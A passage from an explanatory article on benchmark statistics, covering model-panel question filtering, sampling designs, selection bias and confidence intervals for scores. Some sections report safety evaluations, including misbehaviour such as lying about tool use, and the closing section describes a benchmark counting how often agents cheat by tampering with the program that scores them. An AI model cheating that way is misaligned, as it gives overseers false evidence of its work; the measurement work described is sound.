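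Even the MMLU-Pro result does not isolate the effect of the panel. Human experts removed more questions after the filter, and the released files do not show which removals were theirs. The retained questions are also harder, which by itself makes weak systems guess more. When Li compared the retained questions with random subsets matched on subject, estimated difficulty and answer key, some excess reordering remained among systems scoring near chance and among Llama-2's descendants, but the matched subsets were still slightly easier. Li also did not test whether a panel drawn from more model lines gives a better ranking.

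### Faulty questions pass the filter

A model that answers correctly will still fail a question whose answer key is wrong. Suppose 1% of the candidate questions have a wrong key and no panel member matches it. A filter that keeps 5% of all candidates keeps all of these, and they make up 20% of the finished test.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, in which 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) treated model failures as a sign that a question might be flawed, not as a reason to keep it. It removed the roughly 10% of questions that at least 31 of 36 models got wrong, after inspection found ambiguous wording and questions with several right answers. *ARCH-B* likewise sent the questions that had passed its filter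 to manual review, since a question that every model misses may be hard, ambiguous or invalid.

Disagreement among human annotators is another warning sign. Phang and colleagues found that filtering kept too many items on which annotators disagreed, so comparisons between models depended heavily on the most disputed answers.

### What to look up before using a score

1. Which models voted? Look for the names of the panel members, their lines, and the rule, including what happened to ties. If a compared model or one of its relatives was on the panel, report it separately from the others.
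2. Are the scored answers fresh? If the answers that chose the items also produced the score, the model's own vote may have lowered it and cannot have raised it. Run the model again, and remember that part of the penalty can survive a rerun.
3. What share of the candidates survived? A low share means that the test covers a narrow selection of the original pool, and that faulty questions may be heavily concentrated in it. Check whether people reviewed the items after the filter.

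### A test of easy questions that models miss

Selecting questions that models fail can also produce a set that is easy for people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers began with 321 questions that at least one of five models had missed at least once in four tries. They then wrote close variants of each question and required that every variant also cause at least one failure among the models, by then expanded to seven. The final set has 136 families of four questions each.

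This filter lets through many questions that a model missed only by chance. If five models each get a question right 97% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss in 20 total tries is 46%.

The team tested 18 newer models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On a stricter measure, which requires a model to answer all four questions in a family correctly on each of four tries (16 correct answers in total), the same five averaged 86%. If every try were independent, their single-try scores would imply about 60%. The actual figure is higher because a model tends to miss the same questions repeatedly.

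The exam does well at using fresh answers, because none of the 18 models voted on which questions to include, although their outputs did inform a later quality review. Related models did vote, on a panel of seven with three models from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Having fewer related models on the panel may have slightly helped OpenAI's models, which took first, second and fourth place, but it is unlikely to explain the larger gaps. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind the leader on a single try, ten times the disadvantage Li measured for related models, though Li measured it on programming tasks and under a different rule.

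The human score has the opposite problem, because Kelly and colleagues kept a family only if at least three of four people had solved its original question. They report that people got 90.8% of the remaining originals right, but they calculated this from the same answers they had used to select the questions, so new volunteers would probably score somewhat lower. Before that selection and the quality review, the figure was 80.3%. The review removed 115 of the 251 families that people had found easy enough, for reasons such as ambiguity and wrong answer keys.

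A score on this exam is good evidence that a model can fail at simple tasks, and it can help to compare models on the kinds of question that tripped up earlier ones. It does not show how often a model fails in ordinary use, and Kelly and colleagues note that their questions are not a uniform sample of everyday queries. Let k be the share of everyday easy questions that would pass the filter. Then:

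everyday failure rate = k × (failure rate on questions that pass) + (1 − k) × (failure rate on the rest)

Suppose a model fails 3% of the questions that pass and 0.1% of the rest. If k, the share of easy questions that pass, is 5%, the model fails about one easy question in 400. If k is 50%, it fails about one in 65. It scores 97% on the exam either way. Nobody knows k, because the published count starts with the 321 questions that passed, and the team wrote its candidates to make models fail. Estimating the everyday rate would require a sample of the questions people actually ask.

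## Drawing a sample of tasks that supports a general claim

To estimate how often a model succeeds at some kind of work, a benchmark builder needs a list of the tasks involved and a rule for choosing among them. The standard rule is random selection, which gives every task on the list a known chance of being chosen, regardless of how well models do on it. Bean and colleagues found random sampling in fewer than a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed.

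Suppose a software company's programmers completed 40,000 bug fixes and 60,000 new features last year, spread evenly over 500 code repositories. The company wants a 500-item benchmark that shows how often a model would succeed at this work. Each item is expensive to make because someone has to get the repository's software running and write tests.

| Design | How the company picks 500 tasks | Main cost | Claim it supports |
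|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | Every task has the same chance | Setting up about 316 repositories | Success rate on the year's work |
| Stratified | Separate random draws from bug fixes and features | Labelling all 100,000 tasks by type first | Success rate on each type and on the year's work |
| Cluster | 50 random repositories, then 10 random tasks from each | Less certainty from the same number of items | Success rate on the year's work |
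| Targeted | Tasks that seem likely to make the model fail | Finding out where to look | The model can fail in these ways |

Suppose the model succeeds on 70% of the bug fixes and 30% of the features, or 46% of tasks overall. A simple random sample of 500 would estimate the overall rate with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. A stratified sample of 200 bug fixes and 300 features reduces the standard error to 2.0 points, because the mix no longer varies by chance. Stratifying helps more with rare types. If 1% of the tasks are security fixes, a simple random sample will contain about five of them, too few for a separate score. The company could draw 100 instead, as long as it still gave security fixes only 1% of the weight in the overall score.

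Cluster sampling saves the company from setting up more than 250 repositories. But each task is less informative, because tasks from the same repository tend to succeed or fail together. The resulting increase in variance is called the design effect. The repositories must also be chosen at random. SWE-bench's tasks are clustered too, but its builders chose 12 popular projects, so sampling theory doesn't justify extending its results to other projects.

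### Changing the mix afterwards

A benchmark with the wrong mix of tasks is still useful if it has separate scores for each type. Suppose the company already had a benchmark of 400 bug fixes and 100 features. The same model would score:

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%

In the company's actual workload, only 40% of tasks are bug fixes, so the expected success rate is:

0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 46%

The model is the same in both lines, and the 16-point difference comes entirely from the weights. Reweighting also raises the standard error to 2.9 points, because features now count for 60% of the result but make up only 100 of the items. A stratified sample with the right mix would have been as precise with 250 items.

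Reweighting also assumes that the benchmark's bug fixes are about as hard as the company's. If the benchmark's bugs come from popular public projects and the company's are in an old private billing system, correcting the ratio of bugs to features does not correct for that difference.

No set of weights can make up for a type of task that the benchmark doesn't contain. Suppose the workload is really 40% bug fixes, 40% features and 20% design reviews, and the benchmark has no design reviews. With x as the unknown success rate on reviews, the overall rate is:

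0.4 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% + 0.2 × x = 40% + 0.2x

The model's overall success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, because no reviews were tested. Dropping the reviews and rescaling the other weights to add up to 100% gives 50%, but this assumes that the model succeeds on half of the reviews, which nothing in the data supports. The only remedies are to test some reviews or to leave them out of the claim.

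### Why 10,000 items can be worth 400

Builders who can't sample at random often try to compensate by collecting more items. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out how poor a substitute this can be. Let f be the fraction of the population that is in the sample. Then:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The term σ is the standard deviation of the scores across the whole population, and ρ is the correlation between a task's score and whether the task is in the sample (1 if it is, 0 if not). The correlation is positive when tasks the model does well on are more likely to be included. The formula is exact for any sample, random or not, as long as the recorded scores are correct.

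From it, Meng derived an effective sample size, meaning the size of the simple random sample that would have the same average squared error:

effective sample size ≈ f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 items from a population of a million tasks, so f is 0.01, and suppose ρ is 0.005. The effective sample size is then 0.01 / (0.99 × 0.000025), or about 404.

Even a correlation of 0.005 can put the true value well outside a benchmark's confidence interval. Suppose the model can do exactly half of the million tasks. The benchmark then contains about 5,250 of the 500,000 tasks that the model can do and 4,750 of the 500,000 that it can't, so the score is 52.5%, which is 2.5 points too high. The usual standard error for 10,000 items is 0.5 points, which gives a 95% interval from about 51.5% to 53.5% and excludes the true value of 50%. A random sample of 400 would typically also be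 off by 2.5 points, but its interval would be wide enough to include the true value. If the builder collects another 10,000 items with the same slant, the score stays at 52.5% and the interval gets narrower.

It is hard to find out how often such correlations occur because the true average is usually unknown, but elections are an exception. From a large online survey before the 2016 US election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between planning to vote for Donald Trump and answering the survey at all, meaning Trump's supporters were slightly less likely than other voters to respond. At that value, answers from 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as answers from a random sample of 400. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found the problem again in a 2024 survey. The survey's estimates of Trump's vote were within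 the normal range in states with small samples, such as Vermont and Wyoming, but were off by more than 10 standard errors in some of the states with the largest samples.

A benchmark builder can't calculate ρ from the benchmark alone, because every item in it has the same inclusion value of 1. The calculation also requires scores on tasks outside the benchmark. A few hundred randomly drawn tasks can therefore be a valuable check on a large convenience sample. When combining sources, Meng recommends giving small, high-quality samples far more weight than their size suggests.

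Survey analysis software can make a sample look more reliable than it is, because it uses "effective sample size" in an older sense than Meng's. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that the usual version measures only the precision lost to uneven weights. It doesn't account for selection bias, so it can be in the thousands when Meng's figure is 400.

*Big data, big problems* (2021) objects that Meng's measure covers only sampling bias and can't show whether a survey is good enough for tracking trends. It was replying to a paper that had used the measure to discredit two huge surveys on COVID-19 vaccination. Both objections also apply to benchmarks. Meng's ρ doesn't capture errors in the answer key. And if a biased selection of tasks raises two models' scores equally, the bias cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Selection biases a comparison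 only if a task's inclusion is correlated with the difference between the models' scores on it.

### Starting from a list of occupations

There is no complete list of the work people do, but government lists of occupations can be used instead. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) matched 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks to the 1,016 occupations in the US labour market. The tasks were concentrated heavily in programming, while most employment and pay are in other kinds of work.

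OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) chose occupations first and then collected tasks from each. It took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it selected the occupations with the largest total wages among those that are mostly digital, meaning that at least 60% of the work, by a weighted count of tasks, can be done on a computer. This gave 44 occupations. For each occupation, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks based on their own work, and five of the 30 are public.

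GDPval resembles a stratified sample, with occupations as the strata, but the draws within each stratum were not random. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of the professionals who applied, and those professionals chose which parts of their work to submit. An automatic screen also flagged tasks that looked too simple, such as those that would take five minutes. The public set involves 208 of the 1,470 job tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues count in the US government's occupational database. Other experts rated the public tasks 4.5 out of 5 on average for representativeness, which is good evidence that the tasks are realistic. The ratings are weaker evidence that the mix of tasks represents each job, because realistic tasks can still leave out half of a job.

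Every occupation has the same number of tasks, so the overall result counts each occupation equally, however many people work in it. Each task also counts equally, though the public ones take an expert from half an hour to 100 hours. Models did best against the experts on tasks of under two hours and got steadily worse as tasks got longer, so weighting the result by hours of work would make it less favourable to the models. The public set has five tasks per occupation, which is too few to show much about accountants or lawyers alone.

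*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) introduces GDPWorks, a benchmark of 83 tasks that adds 36 occupations GDPval lacks. The paper estimates that the median task takes 4.0 hours, against 2.34 for GDPval, and warns that the tasks are not a GDP-weighted sample. *JobBench* (2026) objects to choosing tasks mainly by economic value, which it links to a story about replacing workers, and builds on surveys of workers instead. Both choices are reasonable, because a forecast of AI's effect on wages and a tool for deciding what to delegate concern different populations of tasks.

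### Starting from real traffic

A company that runs a chatbot has records of what people ask it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used OpenAI's records to estimate how often a new model would misbehave. They drew users' messages uniformly at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to that message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment or lying about using a tool. After release, the team ran the same checks on real traffic to see how accurate the forecasts were.

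The sample is random, so the results estimate rates in actual use, at least for eligible traffic. The sampling unit is a message, so someone who sends 100 messages a day counts 100 times as much as someone who sends one.

The forecasts were informative but far from exact. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but they did better on most categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. The worst forecast was 1.7 incidents per 100,000 replies, while the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Without those, the biggest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A good sample of tasks therefore doesn't help much if the test conditions differ from those in which the model is used.

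Outside researchers generally can't use this design, because user conversations are private, as OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog. Williams and colleagues therefore also tested WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. That is a respectable result for data from 2023 and 2024, but the data came from an OpenAI product and may work less well for other companies' models.

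| Source pool | Size | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' work in 44 occupations (GDPval) | 1,320 tasks | Physical work, talking to colleagues, proprietary software, personal data, unwritten know-how |
| ChatGPT conversations | About 1.3 million | Enterprise customers, access through the developer interface, the coding agent Codex, temporary chats, file attachments, users who don't share their data |
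| WildChat | 100,000 for each model tested | Recent uses, and people unwilling to publish their chats |

Traffic also underrepresents tasks that users believe a chatbot can't do, so the hardest and most valuable tasks may be almost absent until a better model arrives and people start trying them. Williams and colleagues warn that past traffic may not match the use of a more capable model. GDPval is less exposed to this problem because it starts from jobs, whether or not anyone uses AI for them. But traffic includes uses that no list of occupations would suggest. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) argues that some failures appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

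### Can anyone sample "all coding tasks"?

No list of coding tasks exists to sample from, and any list would go out of date as tools change what programmers do. People also disagree about what belongs on it. Diddee and colleagues point out that "coding ability" may mean Python syntax to one person and concurrency in Go (running several things at once) to another, and conclude that whether a benchmark is valid depends on who is asking. Even with an agreed list, someone would have to decide what counts as one task. Small edits make up most of the population if a task is a single request to an assistant, but almost none of it if a task is a finished project.

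The best counterargument is that surveys often don't need a complete list. A pollster without a list of residents can draw districts at random, then streets, then households, and at each stage needs a list only of the next level down. A benchmark builder could likewise draw employers, then teams, then tasks from each team's records. This would work in principle, but it needs the cooperation of employers, who mostly keep their code private, and those who agree may differ from those who refuse. Even GDPval, which was well funded, followed explicit rules only at the upper levels, and its last step depended on what volunteers chose to submit.

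The practical answer is to declare a narrower population that does have a list. The invented company can sample "tasks our programmers completed last year" without defining coding in general. Williams and colleagues similarly tested simulated tool use on about 120,000 runs of Codex, sampled uniformly from work by OpenAI employees for which they had the full state of the code. The declaration should name the list, the dates, the unit and the exclusions. The builder should write it before drawing any items, because any collection looks representative if the population can be defined afterwards.

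Narrowing a claim to one company's tasks limits its use to other companies. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) asks researchers to use established benchmarks, and contrasts this with advice from human–computer interaction to run a modest test on representative inputs. Established benchmarks make studies comparable, but a sample of a company's own work is more useful to it when choosing a model, because the sample better predicts results on that work.

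### When to look for failures on purpose

Random sampling is a bad way to find rare hazards. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of one million, and a 95% chance of seeing it would require a sample of about 30 million. Yet a service with enough users will produce it. OpenAI considers targeted evaluations better than its traffic simulation for risks that are rare but severe. If one failure of a certain kind would justify delaying a release, finding one matters more than knowing how often it happens.

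The failure rate on a targeted test is a different quantity from the rate in use. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" are real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues list GPT-5.4's results on them alongside what happened after release:

| Category | Failures on targeted prompts | Failures in use, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
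| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |

For violence, the failure rate on targeted prompts is more than 1,200 times the rate in use. This ratio differs by category, so dividing every targeted rate by 1,200 would not give the rates in use. Violence was 2.5 times as common as sexual content on the targeted prompts, but sexual content was eight times as common as violence in use. The targeted prompts produced no failures for non-violent wrongdoing.

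Targeted tests can also be misleading about whether a new model is better than the last one. Across three releases, a category's rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The traffic simulation showed the correct direction in 12 of them. The targeted prompts showed the correct direction in seven, the wrong direction in three, and no change in three.

A builder can both find failures and estimate their overall rate by oversampling risky cases at random, with known probabilities, and then reweighting the results. Suppose an automatic filter flags 1% of conversations as risky. The builder tests 1,000 random flagged conversations and 1,000 random unflagged ones, and finds 50 failures among the flagged and none among the unflagged. The flagged conversations contribute 1% × 5% = 0.05% to the overall failure rate. But no failures in 1,000 tests is compatible with a true rate of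 up to about 0.3%, and unflagged conversations are 99% of the traffic. The overall rate could therefore be anywhere from roughly 0.05% to 0.35%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the unflagged conversations, so the builder should use the next 10,000 tests on them.

OpenAI's LASER, which uses classifiers and reasoning models to select what OpenAI calls high-value data for evaluation, would need the same kind of correction before anyone could read its failure rates as rates in use. Pernice and Aranguri (2026) instead estimate the rate of very rare failures by extrapolation. They start with a less safety-trained version of the model, in which the failures are common, and measure how the rate falls along a series of blends between that version and the real model. They report needing 30 times fewer runs than with plain random sampling. This reduction depends on the trend continuing into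 the range where failures are too rare to observe directly.

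## Working out how uncertain the score is

Even a perfectly random sample of items leaves some uncertainty in the score. Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because the model's answers change from run to run, while an estimate of generalized accuracy also depends on which items were chosen.

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described a mistake in the analysis of language experiments, which he called the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Suppose researchers time people reading 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and people read the nouns faster. The usual statistical tests allowed for differences between readers but treated the 20 nouns as if they were all the nouns in the language. A clear result therefore meant that new readers would probably also be faster with those 20 nouns, but it didn't show that nouns in general are quicker to read, however many readers took part. In a benchmark, the items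 correspond to the words and repeated runs correspond to the readers.

### What more runs can fix

Researchers at Princeton University point out in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. One may always fail the same tasks, which its users can learn to avoid, while another may fail different tasks each time. In an invented example, two models each average 70% accuracy on 100 tasks. The steady model always solves the same 70, and the erratic model has a 70% chance of solving each task.

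| Model | Runs of each task | Standard error for these 100 tasks | Standard error for similar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | 0 | 4.6 points |
| Steady | 5 | 0 | 4.6 points |
| Erratic | 1 | 4.6 points | 4.6 points |
| Erratic | 5 | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |

One run of each task was not enough to tell these models apart, so the Princeton researchers ran every task five times when they tested 14 models.

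Real models fall somewhere between the two. Miller considers a case where a model's chances of success on different questions are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Two runs of each question reduce the standard error for similar questions by 18%, four runs reduce it by 29%, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than 42%. The coding models that Zhou and colleagues tested gave more consistent results from run to run, so unlimited runs would have reduced the median model's standard error by only 14%.

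Miller advises against removing this variation by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At temperature zero, a model facing a true-or-false question always gives the answer it was already more likely to give, so a 60% chance of being right becomes 100% and a 40% chance becomes 0%. In Miller's evenly spread case, the standard error from a single run stays the same, but further runs can no longer reduce it. The change can also shift the score even though the model's knowledge is the same. If the chances of success range from one third to 100%, the expected score rises from 67% to 75%.

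For questions with a one-word answer and no written reasoning, it is better to score the model by the probability it gives to the right answer, because this removes all variation between runs.

### An interval for 24 out of 30

When each item is right or wrong and the items are independent, the standard error for similar items is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / N)

The standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p) / N), where p is the share of items the model got right and N is the number of items. Suppose a model solves 24 of 30 competition problems, or 80%. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) = 0.073, or 7.3 percentage points. (Software that divides by N − 1 instead of N gives 7.4.) Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the standard error is equal to about two problems.

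The most common 95% interval, called the normal interval after the bell curve it relies on, extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from 66% to 94%. It uses the standard error for a model whose true accuracy is 80%, even at the ends of the interval, where a different true accuracy would give a different standard error.

The Wilson interval corrects this by calculating the standard error from each possible true accuracy instead of from the observed score. It includes every true accuracy that is within 1.96 of these standard errors of the score. At a true accuracy of 63%, the standard error on 30 problems is 8.8 points, so a score of 80% is just within range. At 90%, the standard error is only about 5.5 points, so a score of 80% is near the bottom of the range. The Wilson interval therefore runs from 63% to 90%, extending further below the score than above it.

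Either way, the interval is nearly 30 points wide. Halving it would take four times as many problems. Narrowing the normal interval to 1 point either side would take about 6,100 problems, and the AIME has only 30 a year.

The formula with p works only for right-or-wrong scoring. If answers can receive partial credit, the standard error is the standard deviation of the item scores divided by √N. Miller found that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models used the right-or-wrong formula for every benchmark, including those with partial credit, where it tends to make intervals too wide.

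### Comparing two models on the same items

Many people compare models by checking whether their intervals overlap. This often hides a real difference, because both models faced the same items. In an invented example, A and B answer the same 500 questions:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 360 | 40 |
| A wrong | 20 | 80 |

A scores 80%, with an interval from 76.5% to 83.5%, and B scores 76%, with an overlapping interval from 72.3% to 79.7%. If the models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of A's 4-point lead would be 2.6 points, the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors. The interval for the lead would then run from −1.1 to 9.1 points.

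But the 440 questions on which the models got the same result say nothing about which is better. Only the other 60 do, and A won 40 of them. Let a be the number of questions that only A got right, and b the number that only B got right. Then:

standard error of the lead = √(a + b − (a − b)² / N) / N

This gives √(60 − 0.8) / 500, or 1.5 points. The interval for A's lead now runs from 1.0 to 7.0 points, so A is probably better at questions of this kind. The same scores would be weaker evidence if the models had disagreed on more questions. If A alone had got 90 questions right and B alone had got 70, the lead would still be 4 points, but its standard error would be 2.5 points.

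Miller calls the extra precision "free" because it needs no more answers from either model. Calculating it requires both models' scores on every item, so two published averages are not enough. For comparisons, Miller suggests reporting the difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two models' item scores.

### Items that come in groups

The standard error formula for 24 out of 30 also assumes that each item is a separate draw. Reading tests usually ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. The passage and its questions form a cluster. If every cluster has m items, the variance of the average goes up by the design effect:

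design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In this formula, ρ is the correlation between the results on two items from the same cluster. (It is unrelated to the ρ in Meng's formula, which measures biased selection.) Dividing the number of items by the design effect shows how many independent items would give the same precision. For 500 questions in clusters of 10, with a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 500 questions give the same precision as about 179 independent ones.

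| Correlation within a group | Design effect | Independent questions that 500 are worth | Standard error at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 500 | 2.0 points |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 345 | 2.5 points |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 179 | 3.4 points |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 91 | 4.8 points |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 6.5 points |

Writing more questions about the same passages soon adds little precision. With 50 passages and a correlation of 0.2 between questions on the same passage, 10 questions per passage give as much precision as 179 independent questions. Doubling to 20 per passage raises that to only 208, and no number of extra questions can raise it above 250. Adding 50 new passages with 10 questions each also brings the total to 1,000 questions, but raises the equivalent to 357.

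The clustered standard error can be calculated from the results without knowing ρ. The formula subtracts the overall average from each item's score, adds the differences within each cluster, squares the cluster totals, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by N. Suppose a model gets 9, 9, 3 and 7 questions right on four passages with 10 questions each, an average of 7 per passage. The cluster totals are 2, 2, −4 and 0, and their squares add up to 24, so the clustered standard error is √24 / 40, or 12.2 percentage points, compared with 7.2 from the ordinary formula.

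Miller compared the two standard errors on three benchmarks, using results from Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension, and MGSM consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column comes from squaring the ratio of the two standard errors.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Worth about |
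|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 1,000 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 2,900 |

On DROP, the clustered standard error is more than three times the ordinary one, and DROP scores are less precise than RACE-H scores even though DROP has almost three times as many questions. RACE-H also has clusters, but accounting for them hardly changes its standard error, so the presence of clusters alone doesn't show how much they affect the uncertainty.

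What counts as a cluster depends on the claim. If the claim is about these same 588 passages, they are fixed, like Clark's nouns, and only the choice of questions about them adds uncertainty, but if it extends to new passages, the choice of passages adds uncertainty too. The same distinction applies to SWE-bench Verified, where 46% of the tasks come from Django. If results on tasks from the same repository had a correlation of only 0.05, the 500 tasks would provide as much information about other repositories as fewer than 80 independent tasks, even if the 12 repositories had been a random sample.

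### When there are too few items

The normal interval depends on the central limit theorem, which guarantees that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. A benchmark may have too few items for this to hold. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that people apply Miller's formulas to benchmarks of a few dozen items, and argue that the resulting intervals are usually too narrow for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items.

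They tested this with simulated models whose true accuracy they knew. They drew 100 accuracies at random between 0% and 100% and generated 200 sets of results for each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. Then they counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. At 100 items, normal intervals that should have contained it 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. Bootstrapping, a popular method that resamples the observed results thousands of times, also fell short. Wilson and Bayesian intervals did well.

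The simple Bayesian method starts by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to the tally. The table compares the three intervals for a 30-item test.

| Right out of 30 | Normal | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 66% to 94% | 63% to 90% | 63% to 90% |
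| 29 | 90% to 103% | 83% to 99% | 83% to 99% |
| 30 | 100% to 100% | 89% to 100% | 89% to 100% |

Bowyer and colleagues calculated normal intervals for real models on a 20-question test of tool use. Some intervals extended above 100% accuracy, which is impossible. Others contained only 100%, which would mean that the model is never wrong, but a perfect score on so few questions can't prove that.

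A shortfall of 2.5 points at 100 items is modest, but it is an average over all accuracies. Normal intervals from 30 items contain a model's true accuracy almost 95% of the time, as they should, when that accuracy is 80%, but only 78% of the time when it is 95%. The main reason is that a model with a true accuracy of 95% has a 21% chance of getting all 30 items right, which produces an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval contains the truth 94% of the time in the same case. So the objection matters most when scores are close to 0% or 100%, as the best models' scores now are on many tests. Since the Wilson interval takes one line of code, there is little reason to use the normal one for a single score on a small right-or-wrong test.

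Clustered questions are harder to handle. In the simulations that included them, neither the ordinary nor the clustered standard error gave reliable intervals when there was little data. The four-passage example shows why. Its 12.2 points were calculated from only four totals, and one unusual passage could have doubled or halved that figure. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own accuracy and estimates how much these accuracies differ. However, someone has to choose the model's starting assumptions, and with few clusters those choices affect the result. Miller's clustered formula is a reasonable choice for DROP, which has hundreds of passages.

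### Modelling the difficulty of each item

Keller and colleagues, in the NIST report numbered AI 800-3, analysed 22 models on three benchmarks with generalized linear mixed models, which other sciences have used for decades. The benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). In its simplest form, such a statistical model gives each AI model an ability and each item a difficulty:

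log-odds of a right answer = ability − difficulty

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong. An item of average difficulty is set at 0, so a model with an 80% chance of getting it right has an ability of 1.39. On an item with a difficulty of 1, the model's log-odds drop to 0.39, which is a 60% chance. A model with a 50% chance on the average item would drop to 27% on the harder one.

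Fitting the equation to all the models' results separates variation between items from variation between runs on the same item. NIST gives the example of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables of data and the other about whether logical arguments are valid. A set of models averaged about 83% on both. Their answers to each question were more consistent on the table task, but their performance varied more from one question to another. More runs would therefore reduce uncertainty more on the logic task, while supporting a claim about new table problems mainly requires testing more table problems.

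On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model and averaging gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the mixed model's intervals were narrower. That precision depends on extra assumptions, usually including that item difficulties follow a bell curve, which would be wrong for a benchmark made up of very easy and nearly impossible questions. NIST notes that the method offers some ways to check its assumptions, and that its advantage holds when the model fits the data. The mixed model's difficulty estimates are useful even to someone who prefers plain averages. They were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels, so a builder who balances a test by those labels may not be balancing difficulty for AI models.

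The NIST analysis also helps explain how a model's lead can be clear on a benchmark's own items but unclear on other items like them. In an invented example, model A leads model B by 4 points on 100 items, and each model is run 10 times on each item. The sum of the two models' variances within items, V, is 0.1. The variance of A's true lead from item to item, D, is 0.09, because A is much better on some items and worse on others.

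| Claim | Standard error of the lead | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better on these 100 items | √(V / (100 × 10)) | 1.0 point | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| A is better on similar items | √((D + V / 10) / 100) | 3.2 points | −2.2 to 10.2 |

A really is better on these 100 items, but B could easily do better on another 100. Running each of the same items a thousand times would still leave the second standard error at 3.0 points.

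### Many runs of 25 scenarios

Tests of AI agents often have few items and many runs, because building a realistic environment costs much more than running an agent in it again. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 as a public record of safety tests, includes a benchmark that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. For each of 20 models, it publishes the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

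Faisal reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, so each scenario had at least five runs. Some must have had more, because with exactly 125 equally weighted runs every rate would be a multiple of 0.8%, and the published rates include 1.1% and 4.1%.

Running each scenario more times reduces the uncertainty less than one might expect. An agent that always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others has a cheating rate of 4%. The table gives Wilson intervals for its cheating rate in similar scenarios, calculated first by counting every run as independent and then by counting each scenario once.

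| Runs per scenario | Total runs | Interval if runs were independent | Interval from 25 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 125 | 1.7% to 9.0% | 0.7% to 19.5% |
| 100 | 2,500 | 3.3% to 4.8% | 0.7% to 19.5% |

The extra 2,375 runs only confirm that the agent cheats in that scenario and don't show how many other scenarios would have the same effect. In terms of the design effect, each scenario is a cluster whose runs have a correlation of 1. Real agents are less consistent than this one, so the right interval for them lies between these extremes. Scenarios that share an environment may also produce similar behaviour, in which case there are effectively fewer than 25 independent observations.

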